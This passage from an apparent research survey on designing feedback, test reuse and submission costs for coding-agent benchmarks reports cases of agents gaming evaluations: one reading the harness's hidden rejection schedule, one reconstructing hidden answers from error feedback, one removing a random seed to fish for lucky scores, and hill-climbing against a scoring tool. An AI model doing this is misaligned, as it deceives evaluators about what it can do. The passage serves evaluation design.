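| Kimi K3 | same | 29.5% | 46.8% | 58.7% after eight rounds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | fresh | 16.8% | 44.5% | 28.8% after four rounds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | fresh | 12.6% | 37.1% | 14.4% after four rounds |

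When the conversation continued, naming the tests once helped about as much as three bare rejections. In a fresh conversation, even four bare rejections helped much less than naming the tests once. Cuadron and Gupta suggest that repeated rejections leave the agent with the same mistaken belief about what it built, whereas a test name gives it a fact that contradicts the belief. The agent can also infer a good deal about what a test checks from a name like "test_argument_decorator". The experiment therefore measures the effect of descriptive names, and identifying the tests only by number would probably have helped much less.

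Even with the test names, more than half of the mistakes survived the repair round. In the fresh conversations, agents also broke working code more often when they had the names. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a test that had to keep passing in 12.0% of rounds with names and 7.2% without, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 12.6% and 4.9%. But agents also repaired far more mistakes with the names, so both models broke working code less often per successful repair.

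### Verdicts that are sometimes wrong

A hidden test may fail at random, perhaps because it depends on timing, and cause the harness to reject correct work. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by deliberately rejecting a share of correct submissions, in 100 chains for each of two models. GPT-6 Astra completed 49 chains without verdicts and 64 with accurate ones. It also completed 64 when one in ten correct submissions was rejected, and 53 when half were. GPT-5.6 completed 44 chains without verdicts, 60 with accurate ones, and 58 and 47 at the same two rejection rates.

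The agents rarely did harm after a false rejection, and their work still passed in about 98% of cases. But when half of the correct submissions were rejected, unnecessary repairs took about a third of all model calls. Under a hard gate, each false rejection would also use up a submission and keep the next stage closed.

In the first version of this experiment, the harness stored its schedule of false rejections in a directory that the agents could read. GPT-5.6 opened at least one of the files in 13% to 19% of runs, and it answered 11.3% of false rejections by resubmitting the same code unchanged. After the researchers moved the files where the agents couldn't read them, this rate fell to 1.4%. Restricting the information in a verdict limits what an agent can learn only if the agent can't find other evidence in the harness.

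### What used tests give away

The closest evidence on what released tests do is Cuadron and Gupta's side experiment, which found a gain of 4 to 5 percentage points. An early version of their harness applied the hidden tests inside the agent's own container and left them there. They later repeated the runs with the tests removed and compared the same requests under both conditions, 296 for Claude Fable 5 and 280 for GPT-5.6. The tests for the new request stayed hidden in both conditions.

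The researchers did not test how much of the gain came from protection against regressions and how much from hints about interfaces. The gain was about the same whether the agent or the project's developers had written the earlier code, which fits either explanation.

One BOBA-Bench run shows how readable tests can protect earlier work. GPT-5.6 had added three functions to a library for command-line programs, and two of them could also be used alone. The next request asked for all three to work together. In its new conversation, the agent decided there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its change made the combination work but broke the two functions when used alone. All 41 application tests it could see passed, because they didn't include the hidden tests for the earlier request. With those tests in the repository, the agent would have seen two failures before it submitted.

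Hints about interfaces instead help the agent with code it hasn't written yet. An agent that copies an error format from the month-name tests may pass relative-date tests it would otherwise have failed, without being any better at handling dates. If the requirements already state the format, the agent learns nothing new about it from the old tests.

*ICAE-Bench* (2026) found that the model GLM-5.1 did better when its workspace included example test files. The paper attributes this mainly to the agent being able to run the files immediately and debug from the output. Agents without the files had to piece together the same information by asking questions and build their own checks.

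An evaluator could separate these effects by comparing four groups of agents. The first could run the old tests but not read them, the second would get a list of names, signatures and message formats but no tests, the third would get the full text of the old tests, and the fourth would get nothing. The harness should also record whether each failure involves an old test or a new one, because protection against regressions should reduce failures on old tests, while interface hints should mainly reduce failures on new ones.

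Readable tests can also mislead an agent if they are out of date. In another BOBA-Bench run, Claude Fable 5 had to add one function to a library and noticed that two of the project's visible tests were failing. An earlier request had changed the required output, and only the hidden tests reflected the change. The agent changed the working code to satisfy the old tests, which broke two hidden ones. A harness that retires an outdated test should therefore also replace or delete the agent's copy.

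### Choosing a verdict before and after a pass

The protocol reuses a stage's tests until the agent passes, so there is good reason to reveal little about them. A pass/fail verdict suits an evaluation of whether agents can find their own mistakes. Also reporting the phase in which the submission failed reveals almost nothing about the tests, and it saves the agent from looking for a bug in its date handling when the program failed to start in the harness's container.

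The case for returning a count is weaker, because a count makes probing easier without identifying the fault. There is little evidence on how much a count helps. Sharma and colleagues gave every agent a count, so their study does not compare counts with a plain pass/fail verdict.

If the evaluation measures repairing faults more than finding them, showing the agent a failing input is probably better, provided the harness can then replace that test. This is easy for a date parser with a reference solution. After showing the agent "7 Sept 2026", the harness can retire that test and generate another date with the same abbreviation. An agent that only stored the answer to the first date will fail on the second. *CodeARC* similarly searches for a new disagreement each time the agent submits. Hand-written tests are harder to replace, so giving the agent only the names of the tests it failed may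 be a reasonable compromise if the names aren't too descriptive.

After a pass, the 50 tests serve only as regression tests, so there is less reason to hide them. Releasing them makes sense if the evaluator wants every agent to start the next stage with the same protection against regressions. The requirements should then state the shared names and formats, so that agents don't have to learn them from the tests. An evaluator who wants to know whether agents guard against regressions on their own should keep the tests hidden. The harness could still report whether a rejected submission failed old tests, new tests or both. Including a pass, there are four possible replies, so each reply carries at most 2 bits.

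Evaluators also need to give every agent the same kind of verdict and publish what it contained, because agents' gains on BOBA-Bench were as uneven as those in the study by Feng and colleagues. GLM-5.3 completed 46.4% of the chains on its first attempts, and GPT-5.6 45.7%. When Cuadron and Gupta added one bare "failed" message and one repair round after each failed request, GLM-5.3 rose to 68.6% but GPT-5.6 only to 46.8%.

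## How many tests a stage needs when the agent can resubmit

A program that passes all 50 hidden tests of a stage may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover, and each resubmission makes such a lucky pass more likely. Designers can calculate how many tests keep that risk low if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program should handle. Software tests rarely are, so these calculations can guide the design of a stage but can't certify that a program is correct.

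### One submission

Let *p* be a program's failure rate, the share of inputs it gets wrong. It passes one random test with probability 1 - *p* and all 50 with probability (1 - *p*)^50. A program with a failure rate of 2% passes 36% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 10% passes 0.5% of the time. The 95% limit is the failure rate at which the chance of passing is exactly 5%:

```
(1 - p)^50 = 0.05
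p = 1 - 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058
```

After a pass, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below 5.8%, because a worse program would have passed less than 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 tests. The 95% is not the share of passing programs that meet the limit. If an agent submits only programs that fail more often than the limit allows, none of the ones that pass will meet it.

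### The best of 12 submissions

Now suppose the agent has written 12 programs in advance, and the stage counts as passed if any of them passes the same 50 tests. The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. If all 12 programs have a failure rate of at least *p*, the chance that one of them passes is therefore at most 12 times the chance for a single program:

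```
12 × (1 - p)^50 = 0.05
p = 1 - (0.05/12)^(1/50) = 0.104
```

The limit rises from 5.8% to 10.4%. The 10.4% figure is conservative because 12 similar programs would mostly pass or fail together. Bringing the limit back to 5.8% takes 92 tests. Allowing 24 programs at that limit takes only 12 more tests, because the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of programs.

### When each submission depends on earlier verdicts

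Real agents don't write their 12 programs in advance. They adapt each submission to the results of earlier ones, so the later programs depend on the hidden tests. This can make a test set useless. In many machine-learning competitions, entrants can see the inputs but not the answers. If there are 50 yes/no answers and the harness reports how many are right, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject can get all 50 right within 51 submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching the count.

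A pass/fail verdict reveals much less, but repeated use still causes errors. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model on the same 100 test cases and learned only whether each change was approved. The starting model was already optimal, so no change could improve it. A rule that allowed a 10% chance of error on each test approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulated runs. Procedures that corrected for repeated testing kept that share to the intended 10%. Running 50 uncorrected tests would produce false approvals even if the developer ignored the verdicts, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the 75%.

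Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many tests are enough when a developer revises a model in response to pass/fail verdicts. Their system, ease.ml/ci, checks each new version of the model against hidden examples and returns a verdict. They assume that the developer's next model depends only on the first model and the verdicts so far. There are therefore two possible second models, one after a pass and one after a failure, and four possible third models. *H* verdicts can come in 2^*H* different sequences, and across all of these the developer could submit at most 2^*H* − 1 different models.

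This tree of possible models is fixed before the harness runs any tests, so the union bound can cover every model in it, although the developer will submit only the models along one path. The argument also holds for an agent that makes random choices, as long as its random numbers are independent of the tests.

Renggli and colleagues apply this to gates that require a certain accuracy, such as 80%, instead of a perfect score. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the accuracy measured on *n* random tests exceeds the true accuracy by more than *ε* with probability at most exp(-2*nε*²). If there are *K* possible models and the total chance of error must not exceed *δ*, then:

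```
K × exp(-2nε²) = δ
n = (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

with K = 2^H:
n = (H ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)
```

Their example has 32 submissions, an error margin of 5 percentage points, and a 0.01% chance of error.

| What the developer learns | Models to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model only | 1 | 1,843 |
| 32 models, no verdicts | 32 | 2,536 |
| 32 models, pass/fail after each | 2^32 | 6,279 |
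| 32 models, new tests for each | 32 | 32 sets of 2,536, or about 81,000 |

Reusing one test set with pass/fail verdicts takes far fewer tests than replacing the set for every submission. Each extra verdict adds about 139 tests. Greater precision adds many more, and narrowing the margin from 5 points to 1 raises the requirement from 6,279 tests to almost 157,000.

Such numbers are manageable for ease.ml/ci because its tests are labelled examples, and the ease.ml/ci paper assumes that an engineer can label one in two seconds. The paper considers 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models reasonable. Hidden software tests take much longer to write, and the suites in *BackendForge* average only about 140 tests.

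A strict gate, which requires a program to pass every test, needs fewer tests than a gate that measures accuracy. Passing 59 out of 59 tests is enough to show with 95% confidence that a single program's failure rate is below 5%, while measuring its accuracy to within 5 points takes 600 tests by Hoeffding's inequality. But the strict gate would also reject a program with a 1% failure rate about 45% of the time.

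Renggli and colleagues also reduce the number of labels needed by using the similarity between successive models. Suppose the gate tests whether a new model is more accurate than the old one, to within 1 point. Over 32 pass/fail verdicts, the general formula requires 641,684 examples. If the new model changes at most 10% of the old one's answers, about 67,000 examples are enough, and only those on which the two models disagree need labels. An evaluator could similarly run two versions of the date parser on many random inputs and work out the correct answer only where their outputs differ.

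### Replacing the tests after the first pass

One mode of ease.ml/ci, "firstChange", is close to the release rule in the date example. When a submission fails, the system replies "fail" and keeps using the same test set. When one succeeds, the system replies "pass" and prompts for a new test set. The developer can then receive the old set and use it to build later models.

A test set is retired after its first pass, so every earlier verdict on it must have been a failure. The developer's second model is therefore always the one that follows one failure, the third is the one that follows two, and so on, which leaves 32 models to cover instead of 2^32. With *K* = 32, the formula gives 2,536 tests, the same as when the developer receives no verdicts, which Renggli and colleagues acknowledge might seem counterintuitive. The drawback is that an early pass can retire a test set long before it has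 been used for 32 submissions.

ease.ml/ci is the closest formal precedent for showing an agent the tests it has passed and then using new ones. But it applies the same condition to each new test set, whereas a staged protocol also introduces new requirements.

The same argument applies to the date parser. An agent working on the numeric dates stage receives only "fail" until it passes, so it has at most 12 possible submissions there. The 10.4% limit therefore holds even though the agent responds to verdicts. The limit also holds at later stages if their tests are independent of everything the agent has already seen.

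A more detailed verdict weakens the limit, because the agent can then base its next submission on the kind of failure it had. The table applies the same calculation to 50 tests and 12 submissions.

| Reply after a failed submission | Submissions to cover | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Fail" | 12 | 10.4% |
| "Fail", and whether all the new tests passed | 4,095 | 20.2% |
| Number of new tests passed | about 5 × 10^18 | 60.2% |

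These are worst cases, and few agents would use a count efficiently enough to get near 60%. Still, with only 50 tests, the formal guarantee is almost worthless if the agent sees a count.

Each stage also adds a chance of a false pass. To keep the total chance of error at 5% over four stages, the evaluator can allow 1.25% for each, which raises the failure-rate limit from 10.4% to 12.8%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 134 tests per stage, or 536 in total. A program with a 1% failure rate would then pass a stage's new tests only 26% of the time, so a hard gate would hold up many programs whose failure rates are below the limit.

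### Four fresh sets or one reused set

An evaluator could instead keep a single test set secret and use it for all four gates. With the settings from Renggli and colleagues' example, four fresh sets allow an error of *δ*/4 each:

```
n = (ln 32 + ln(4/0.0001)) / (2 × 0.05²) = 2,813
4 × 2,813 = 11,252
```

If one set serves for the whole run, the harness must cover every history with at most four passes among 32 verdicts. The number of such histories is the number of ways to choose the positions of zero to four passes:

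```
1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960 + 35,960 = 41,449
n = (ln 41,449 + ln(1/0.0001)) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3,969
```

Fresh sets require about 2.8 times as many tests in total as a single set, but the harness can show the agent each set after the agent passes it. If the harness disclosed the single set after the first pass, the agent could store all the answers, and the remaining three gates would measure nothing. When there are no regression tests, fresh sets also reduce the number of tests run per submission from 3,969 to 2,813.

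The evaluator has this choice only if the same tests suit every gate, for example when the first gate requires 80% accuracy and the second requires 90%. In the date example, tests of month names can't check time zones, so each stage needs its own tests. Disclosing a stage's tests after the agent passes then doesn't increase the number of tests needed, although the evaluator can't use them as hidden tests again.

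### Reporting only clear improvements

A leaderboard has the same problem without stages, because entrants keep submitting and each score reveals something about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose reporting a score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin:

1. Start without a best score.
2. Test each submission on the hidden answers.
3. If it beats the best score by more than the margin, round the new score, store it as the best, and report it.
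4. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, the best score can improve only about 100 times. The timing of these improvements and the new scores determine the whole history of replies, so the number of possible histories grows much more slowly than if every submission received its own score. The calculation for at most four passes uses the same idea.

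Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers only the best score so far. For *k* submissions and *n* tests, that score's error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Reporting every score with high precision, as Kaggle did, can produce an error on the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with the number of submissions.

An attacker can submit many random lists of yes/no answers, keep those that score better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. In a test of this attack on Kaggle's method and the Ladder, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 hidden answers. The combined list did no better than chance on the other 8,000, but Kaggle's method gave it a much better score. Under the Ladder, the score stayed within the range expected from chance.

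The Ladder also worked on ordinary submissions. Blum and Hardt used it to recalculate the rankings for 1,785 entries to a Kaggle competition on photo quality and found only small changes among the top ten, none statistically significant. That competition had little overfitting, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does little harm than that it was needed.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the Ladder and reduced the error bound from the order of 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4, so halving the bound takes about 5.7 times as many tests instead of eight. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of tests needed under the Ladder grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. Several copies of an agent that share their verdicts would create a similar problem, so an evaluator should count their submissions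 together.

### Reporting results on several criteria

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection can weaken when a harness reports separate results for several criteria, such as leap years, abbreviations and error messages. With one overall score, the agent learns something new only when a submission sets a record. It may learn more often from several criteria, because a submission with an ordinary overall score can still be the best under some weighting of them.

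Their main result is about how many tests are needed to track the best score under every weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the number of tests grows with log *k*, as it does for a single score. Once there are on the order of log *k* criteria, the number of tests grows with √*k*. This growth remains even if developers learn only which model is approximately best under each weighting.

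Allouah and Duchi tested the weakness on four benchmarks of language models. Their attack combines two existing models through a router, which sends each prompt to one model or the other. The attacker submits thousands of routers that choose at random, keeps those that look good, and combines these by majority vote into a final router. One version of the harness reports only new records in the overall score. The other reports a router's results on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

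The researchers count a false winner when the final router ranks first on the reused tests but not on held-out ones. They ran 250 trials per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Submissions | False winners, overall records only | False winners, results by task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 32,768 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 2,048 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 32,768 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 32,768 | 61.2% | 100% |
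| Average | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out tests. Reporting only overall records reduced the problem but didn't reliably prevent it, partly because this version of the harness accepted any improvement, however small. Requiring a margin of 0.5 percentage points on HELM Capabilities reduced false winners to 8.4% with overall records and 66.8% with results by task. But larger margins can also hide real improvements.

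These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi don't settle how often the same problem arises in ordinary development. They cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting. The attack also relies on varying the answer to each prompt independently, which is harder for an agent that can't see the test inputs. But the reuse from 12 submissions against 50 tests isn't negligible, since the error in Blum and Hardt's attack depends on the ratio of submissions to tests.

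### Letting a success permit or fund the next test

The hard gate resembles the fixed-sequence method in medical statistics. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, covers trials that measure several effects of a drug. The simplest correction it describes is the Bonferroni method, which divides the permitted chance of error among the effects, so four effects get 1.25% each instead of 5%. It also describes the fixed-sequence method, in which researchers order the effects beforehand and test each at the full 5%, but stop at the first failure.

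The 5% error rate doesn't need to be divided among the tests, because testing stops at the first failure. Suppose the drug has the first two effects but not the third. The trial can make a false claim only if it first passes the test for the third effect by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The same reasoning applies to a staged protocol that allows one submission per stage and ends the run after a failure, as Shen and colleagues' *EvoCode-Bench* does. The first bad submission either passes by luck or ends the run, so with 50 new random tests per stage, the 5.8% limit would hold for all the passed stages at once, with 95% confidence. This is no longer true if agents can resubmit, because an agent that fails a stage can repair its program, pass, and get another chance of a false pass at the next stage. The 5% was therefore divided among the four stages in the calculation for 12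 submissions.

The teaching page *Hierarchical Testing* points out that a fixed sequence is brittle, since one failure prevents every later test, however strong the evidence there. More flexible methods arrange the tests in a graph, and when one succeeds, its error allowance passes to others. Feng, Pennello and colleagues adapted these methods to repeated pass/fail testing on one dataset. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 submissions, dividing the allowance equally led to two approved improvements on average. Passing it on after each approval raised this to 4.5, and versions that also accounted for the similarity between successive models reached 5 and 5.5. Agents' submissions also overlap heavily, so an evaluator might benefit from the same methods.

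Alpha-investing goes further and lets a success pay for later tests. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule, in which *W* is the remaining error budget, or wealth, and *α_j* is the chance of error allowed on test *j*:

```
start:            W = α × η
after a failure:  W = W - α_j / (1 - α_j)
after a success:  W = W + ω,  where ω is at most α
```

If the designer chooses *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.95, the starting wealth is 0.0475. A failed test at the 2% level reduces it by about 0.0204, so two failures leave too little for a third test at that level. If the first test succeeds and adds 0.05, the wealth rises to 0.0975, enough for four failures. Greater wealth could allow the next stage to test at a higher level, which requires a smaller test set. For a single submission, ruling out a failure rate of 5.8% takes a set of 66 tests at the 2% level and 50 at the 5% level.

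Without such rewards, the budget can only shrink. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls the result "alpha-death", in which the permitted error becomes so small that almost nothing can succeed. Alpha-investing can avoid this, and *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) notes that the researcher doesn't need to fix the number of tests in advance.

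However, alpha-investing offers a weaker guarantee. According to *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), it limits the expected number of false successes relative to the expected number of successes, which guarantees little about any single sequence of tests. That might be acceptable when averaging over many agents, but in a gated run a single false pass can leave every later stage building on faulty code. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) also reports a concern that researchers could put easy tests first to build up alpha-wealth for uncertain ones. A protocol with trivial opening stages would have the same flaw if passing them relaxed the later gates.

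### Tests that nobody drew at random

All these guarantees depend on how the tests were chosen. Blum and Hardt assume the tests are drawn independently at random from one population. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019) make the same assumption in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* and list it as a limitation of their system, because the population may change or new samples may be unavailable.

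Hubis and colleagues' system, ease.ml/meter, reports on a five-level scale how far a model's results on visible data differ from its results on hidden tests. For ten models, a 1% chance of error and a margin of 1 percentage point, they calculate that new tests for every model would require 380,000 examples. Reusing one set takes 108,000, or 66,000 if the system reports only the worst level so far. The last figure is lower because the worst level so far can only rise, which leaves fewer possible sequences of reports. The same is true of reporting how many stages an agent has passed, since that number can only rise too. All of these figures guarantee the stated margin and chance of error only if the examples are a random sample.

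Someone writing tests for a date parser picks cases that seem likely to cause trouble, with good reason. Fifty random dates have about a 97% chance of not including 29 February, so random testing would usually miss a fault in the handling of leap days. But the test writer can also overlook a whole class of inputs. If every month-name test spells the month in full, a program that rejects "Sept" will pass however many such tests there are.

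Tests from the same author may also duplicate one another. Suppose 50 tests come from five templates, and a program either passes or fails all ten tests from a template. The 50 tests are then worth at most five independent ones, and even if the templates were chosen at random, the 95% limit for one submission would be 45% instead of 5.8%. The counting argument also doesn't cover anything an agent may know about the tests from sources other than the verdicts, such as a public repository in its training data.

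An evaluator can make part of the suite meet the assumption. For dates, a program could choose a random day and format, and a reference solution could supply the correct answer. The limit would then apply to inputs from that program, though not necessarily to dates that real users type. Where an author must write tests by hand, they could write a pool of several hundred for a stage and have the harness draw the hidden set from it at random. A pass would then support a claim about the whole pool, but not about cases the author never considered.

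For the date parser, a reasonable stage might combine 134 generated tests with a smaller set of hand-picked edge cases and require a submission to pass both. The extra cases can only make a false pass less likely, so the 5% limit would still hold for the generated inputs. The evaluator should report the limit with a description of the generator.

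## What a submission should cost

In the date example, a failed submission uses up one of the agent's 12 tries and has no other penalty. An evaluator can make the penalty larger or smaller, which may affect how carefully an agent checks its work before submitting. University teachers worked on this problem long before coding agents existed. One result was Marmoset, a server that collects and tests students' programs and requires students to use tokens to see hidden test results.

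### Marmoset's tokens

The University of Maryland first used Marmoset in its courses in autumn 2004. In his 2006 dissertation, *Marmoset*, Spacco says that the tokens encourage students to start early and think critically about their work.

*Experiences with Marmoset*, by Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues, describes a system in which students receive public tests with each project and can run them as often as they like. The server runs these tests again on every submission, without using any of the student's limited tokens. Once a submission passes them all, the student may spend a token to see how it did on the release tests, which the instructor keeps hidden. In the standard setup, each student has three tokens, and a spent token returns after 24 hours.

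*The Marmoset Project*, from the University of Maryland, gives the example of a student who submits a poker program and might be told that it passed 7 of 12 release tests and that the first two failures were "full_house" and "4_of_a_kind". The paper says students are advised to respond to a failure by first writing their own test that reproduces it, so that they can check the fix before using another token.

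Students can submit without a token but need one to see the result. Some projects also have secret tests, and students see those results only after the deadline. The University of Maryland's *Types of Testing on the Submit Server* explains that students who know they are passing every official test are unlikely to put much effort into writing their own tests.

Students who start early can see more release results under the 24-hour rule. Over a two-week project, a student who begins on the first day can see up to 42, while one who begins on the last day can see only three. The University of Waterloo's 2026 course page *Using Marmoset to submit assignments* describes a stricter version in which only one token returns per day, which lowers the maximum to about 16. The result shows which fifth of the scale the score falls in, with slightly more detail about what went wrong if the score is below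 80%. Students lose no marks for resubmitting, and their best submission counts.

The evidence on how students used their tokens is encouraging but weak. Spacco, Padua-Perez and colleagues surveyed 70 students who had taken a course with Marmoset. 53 preferred release testing to tests after the deadline, 49 said release testing encouraged them to start earlier, and 47 found the feedback useful. Only 24 said release testing made them more relaxed and confident, while 26 said the opposite. On projects with secret tests, 42 kept working after passing all the release tests.

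*Towards improving programming habits to create better computer science course outcomes* (Spacco, Fossati and colleagues, 2013) examined detailed records of students' work in a second programming course. Students who started earlier tended to earn better scores, and students seemed to use their tokens effectively to get feedback and improve. Neither study shows that the tokens caused these habits. The Maryland courses were new when Marmoset was introduced, so the researchers had no earlier version to compare them with, and they considered it ethically difficult to deny some students the system.

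An agent starts when the harness starts it, so it needs no encouragement to begin early. Marmoset's division between unlimited and limited checks is more useful for agents. In the date example, the harness could run the released tests on any version the agent sends, and count a submission only when it reports a verdict on the current stage's hidden tests. The agent could then find out, without using up a submission, whether its program starts in the harness's container.

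### Caps, cooldowns, penalties and running costs

A cap limits the total number of verdicts an agent can get. Each submission therefore uses up an attempt, and the value of that attempt depends on how many are left. Suppose the agent has reached the last stage, worth 25 points, and each submission has an independent 30% chance of passing.

| Submissions left | Chance of passing the stage | Expected points lost by wasting one |
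|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98.6% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 5.25 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.5 |

A cap therefore discourages careless submissions only slightly early in a run but strongly near the end. The Marmoset project page describes similar pressure on students who are down to their last day and last two tokens, and presents it as good preparation for professional work.

A cooldown makes the agent wait between submissions, and its effect depends on the length of the run. With Marmoset's three tokens and 24-hour wait, an agent would get only three results in a 12-hour run. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-hour run with a two-minute cooldown, which allowed about 360 submissions. The agent made 224, so the cooldown barely limited the total. A short wait mainly discourages an agent from changing one value, submitting, and changing the next.

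In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams write programs that must pass hidden tests. Under its usual rules, each rejected submission adds 20 minutes to a team's total time, but only if the team later solves that problem. Total time only breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems. The penalty therefore encourages teams to check their work on problems they expect to solve, but doesn't discourage a last guess at one they are about to abandon.

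The evaluator can also limit the agent's time or compute and let the agent decide how to use it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave each run 5, 10 or 20 minutes. It limited time instead of steps because one step might read a file and another might train a model. But agents can do different amounts of work in the same time. Claude Sonnet 5 typically took 3.6 steps per minute, compared with 6.0 to 7.2 for the three Qwen models. Faults at a model's provider also use up time. In *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 had far more service interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours.

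A charge for time or compute also applies to the agent's own tests, so it can push the agent towards submitting untested work.

### When a guess pays

Suppose an agent is stuck and must either submit a version that will probably fail or give up. Let *p* be the chance that it passes, *V* the points for the stage, and *c* the points lost on a failure. Submitting is worthwhile if:

```
p × V > (1 - p) × c
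p > c / (V + c)
```

If passing the stage earns 25 points and failing loses 2, a guess raises the expected score when its chance of passing is above 7.4%. If a pass also opens later stages, the value of passing, *V*, should include the points the agent expects to earn there. With 40 such points, *V* becomes 65 and the threshold falls to 3.0%.

An agent with a 5% chance of passing would therefore give up if the stage stood alone but keep guessing if the stage opened others. Twelve independent guesses would give it a 46% chance of getting through the gate. The incentive to guess is usually strongest at the first gate, because passing it gives access to the most points. A penalty of 5.2 points would restore the 7.4% threshold. To discourage every guess with less than a 50% chance, the penalty would have to be 65 points, more than twice what the stage itself is worth.

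An agent that isn't stuck can submit now or test more first. Suppose that more testing would find and repair any fault, and that the time it takes is worth *t* points. Testing first always costs *t*. Submitting first costs nothing if the work is already correct, but costs *c* + *t* if it isn't, because the agent pays the penalty and then has to test anyway. On average, submitting first is cheaper if:

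```
(1 - p) × (c + t) < t
p > c / (c + t)
```

With a penalty of 2 and a testing cost of 1, the agent should test first unless its chance of passing is above 67%. The points behind the gate don't affect this choice, because the agent expects to pass either way. A small penalty can make an agent check its work, even if it hardly discourages guesses from an agent that has run out of ideas. If the harness also charges for compute and the testing cost rises to 4, the threshold falls to 33%, and submitting untested work is the better choice more often.

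All this assumes the agent knows the penalties, wants the points, and can judge its chances. Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents in some runs to predict their own scores and found that they were overconfident on average. An overconfident agent will submit too early whatever the penalty. There seems to be no published test of whether agents submit more carefully when they lose points for a failure.

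### When passing lowers the score

Under some scoring rules, an agent can score higher by staying at its current stage than by advancing. Suppose the final score is the percentage of opened tests that the program passes. After three stages of the date example, the program passes 149 of 150 tests, and the agent has found the last fault. If the agent leaves the fault in place, it scores 99.3%. Repairing it opens 50 time-zone tests, and if the program passed 20 of those, the score would fall to 170 out of 200, or 85%.

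Charging for compute can have the same effect. Suppose passing the third stage earns an agent 25 points, and attempting the fourth earns it another 10 on average but incurs a 40-point compute charge. If the agent has to continue after passing the third stage, it ends up 5 points worse off on average than if it had not passed.

The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the points for each stage in advance and letting the agent keep the points it has earned if it stops. Later stages then can't have a negative expected value, because the agent can decline to attempt them. The harness should also save a copy of the program each time it passes a stage, so that a failed attempt at the next one doesn't damage work that already earned points. The ICPC avoids the problem by ranking teams by the number of problems solved and using time only to break ties, so solving another problem never lowers a team's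 rank.

An agent might still pass the third stage and decline the fourth, since it would lose 40 points by attempting it and gain an expected 10. An evaluator who wants to see the attempt has to offer more points or deduct fewer for compute.

### What agents do with hundreds of submissions

*EdgeBench* has 134 tasks in fields such as software, science and games, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. They can submit repeatedly to a separate container with hidden tests and get the feedback the task allows, such as a score or a list of errors. The benchmark has no gates that open new hidden tests, so an agent can keep learning about the same tests throughout the run.

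While developing the tasks, Zhu and colleagues looked for agents that had raised their scores without doing the intended work. In one task, agents had to predict the flow of a fluid behind a cylinder, and the harness reported the size of the error for each case. One agent used these errors to solve for the hidden values. In the simplest version of this method, a guess of 10 with an error of 3 means the hidden value is either 7 or 13, and a second guess shows which. After more than 400 submissions, the agent submitted a lookup table of the reconstructed values and got a perfect score of 1.000. The best physical model the researchers saw submitted scored 0.165.

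Another agent wrote a program to play the dungeon game NetHack. The agent removed a fixed random seed after working out that more variable results would give it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its average score was 484 and its best was 1,501. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five tries will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 311 about 2.9.

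A pass/fail gate has the same weakness if its tests are noisy. A program with a 1% chance of passing on each try has an 11% chance of passing at least once in 12 submissions, and a 96% chance in 311.

These cases come from development and stress tests, and Zhu and colleagues revised or excluded the affected tasks before publishing their results. They also removed or combined feedback that could reveal hidden values, set submission budgets and cooldowns, and tested programs with random behaviour on several hidden seeds. They don't measure how much each remedy helped. For the fluid task, less detailed feedback probably matters more than a cap on submissions, since an agent that sees the error for each case can learn a lot from a few submissions. For NetHack, averaging over hidden seeds reduces the effect of luck on each score, whereas a cap only reduces the number of chances to get a lucky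 score.

Wiedmann and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in ordinary runs. Their agents used specialist scientific models for four tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. In 4,800 runs, agents also had a tool that scored their current answer against the correct one, and they could call it as often as their time allowed. The researchers flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the tool at least five times and made at least half of the repeat calls after only editing files, without rerunning any code.

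The researchers flagged 210 runs, or 4.4%. Most were on the galaxy task, which had only 20 images. The most extreme runs called the tool up to 111 times. The researchers found almost no hill-climbing on a multiple-choice task, although an agent could have changed one answer at a time and watched the score.

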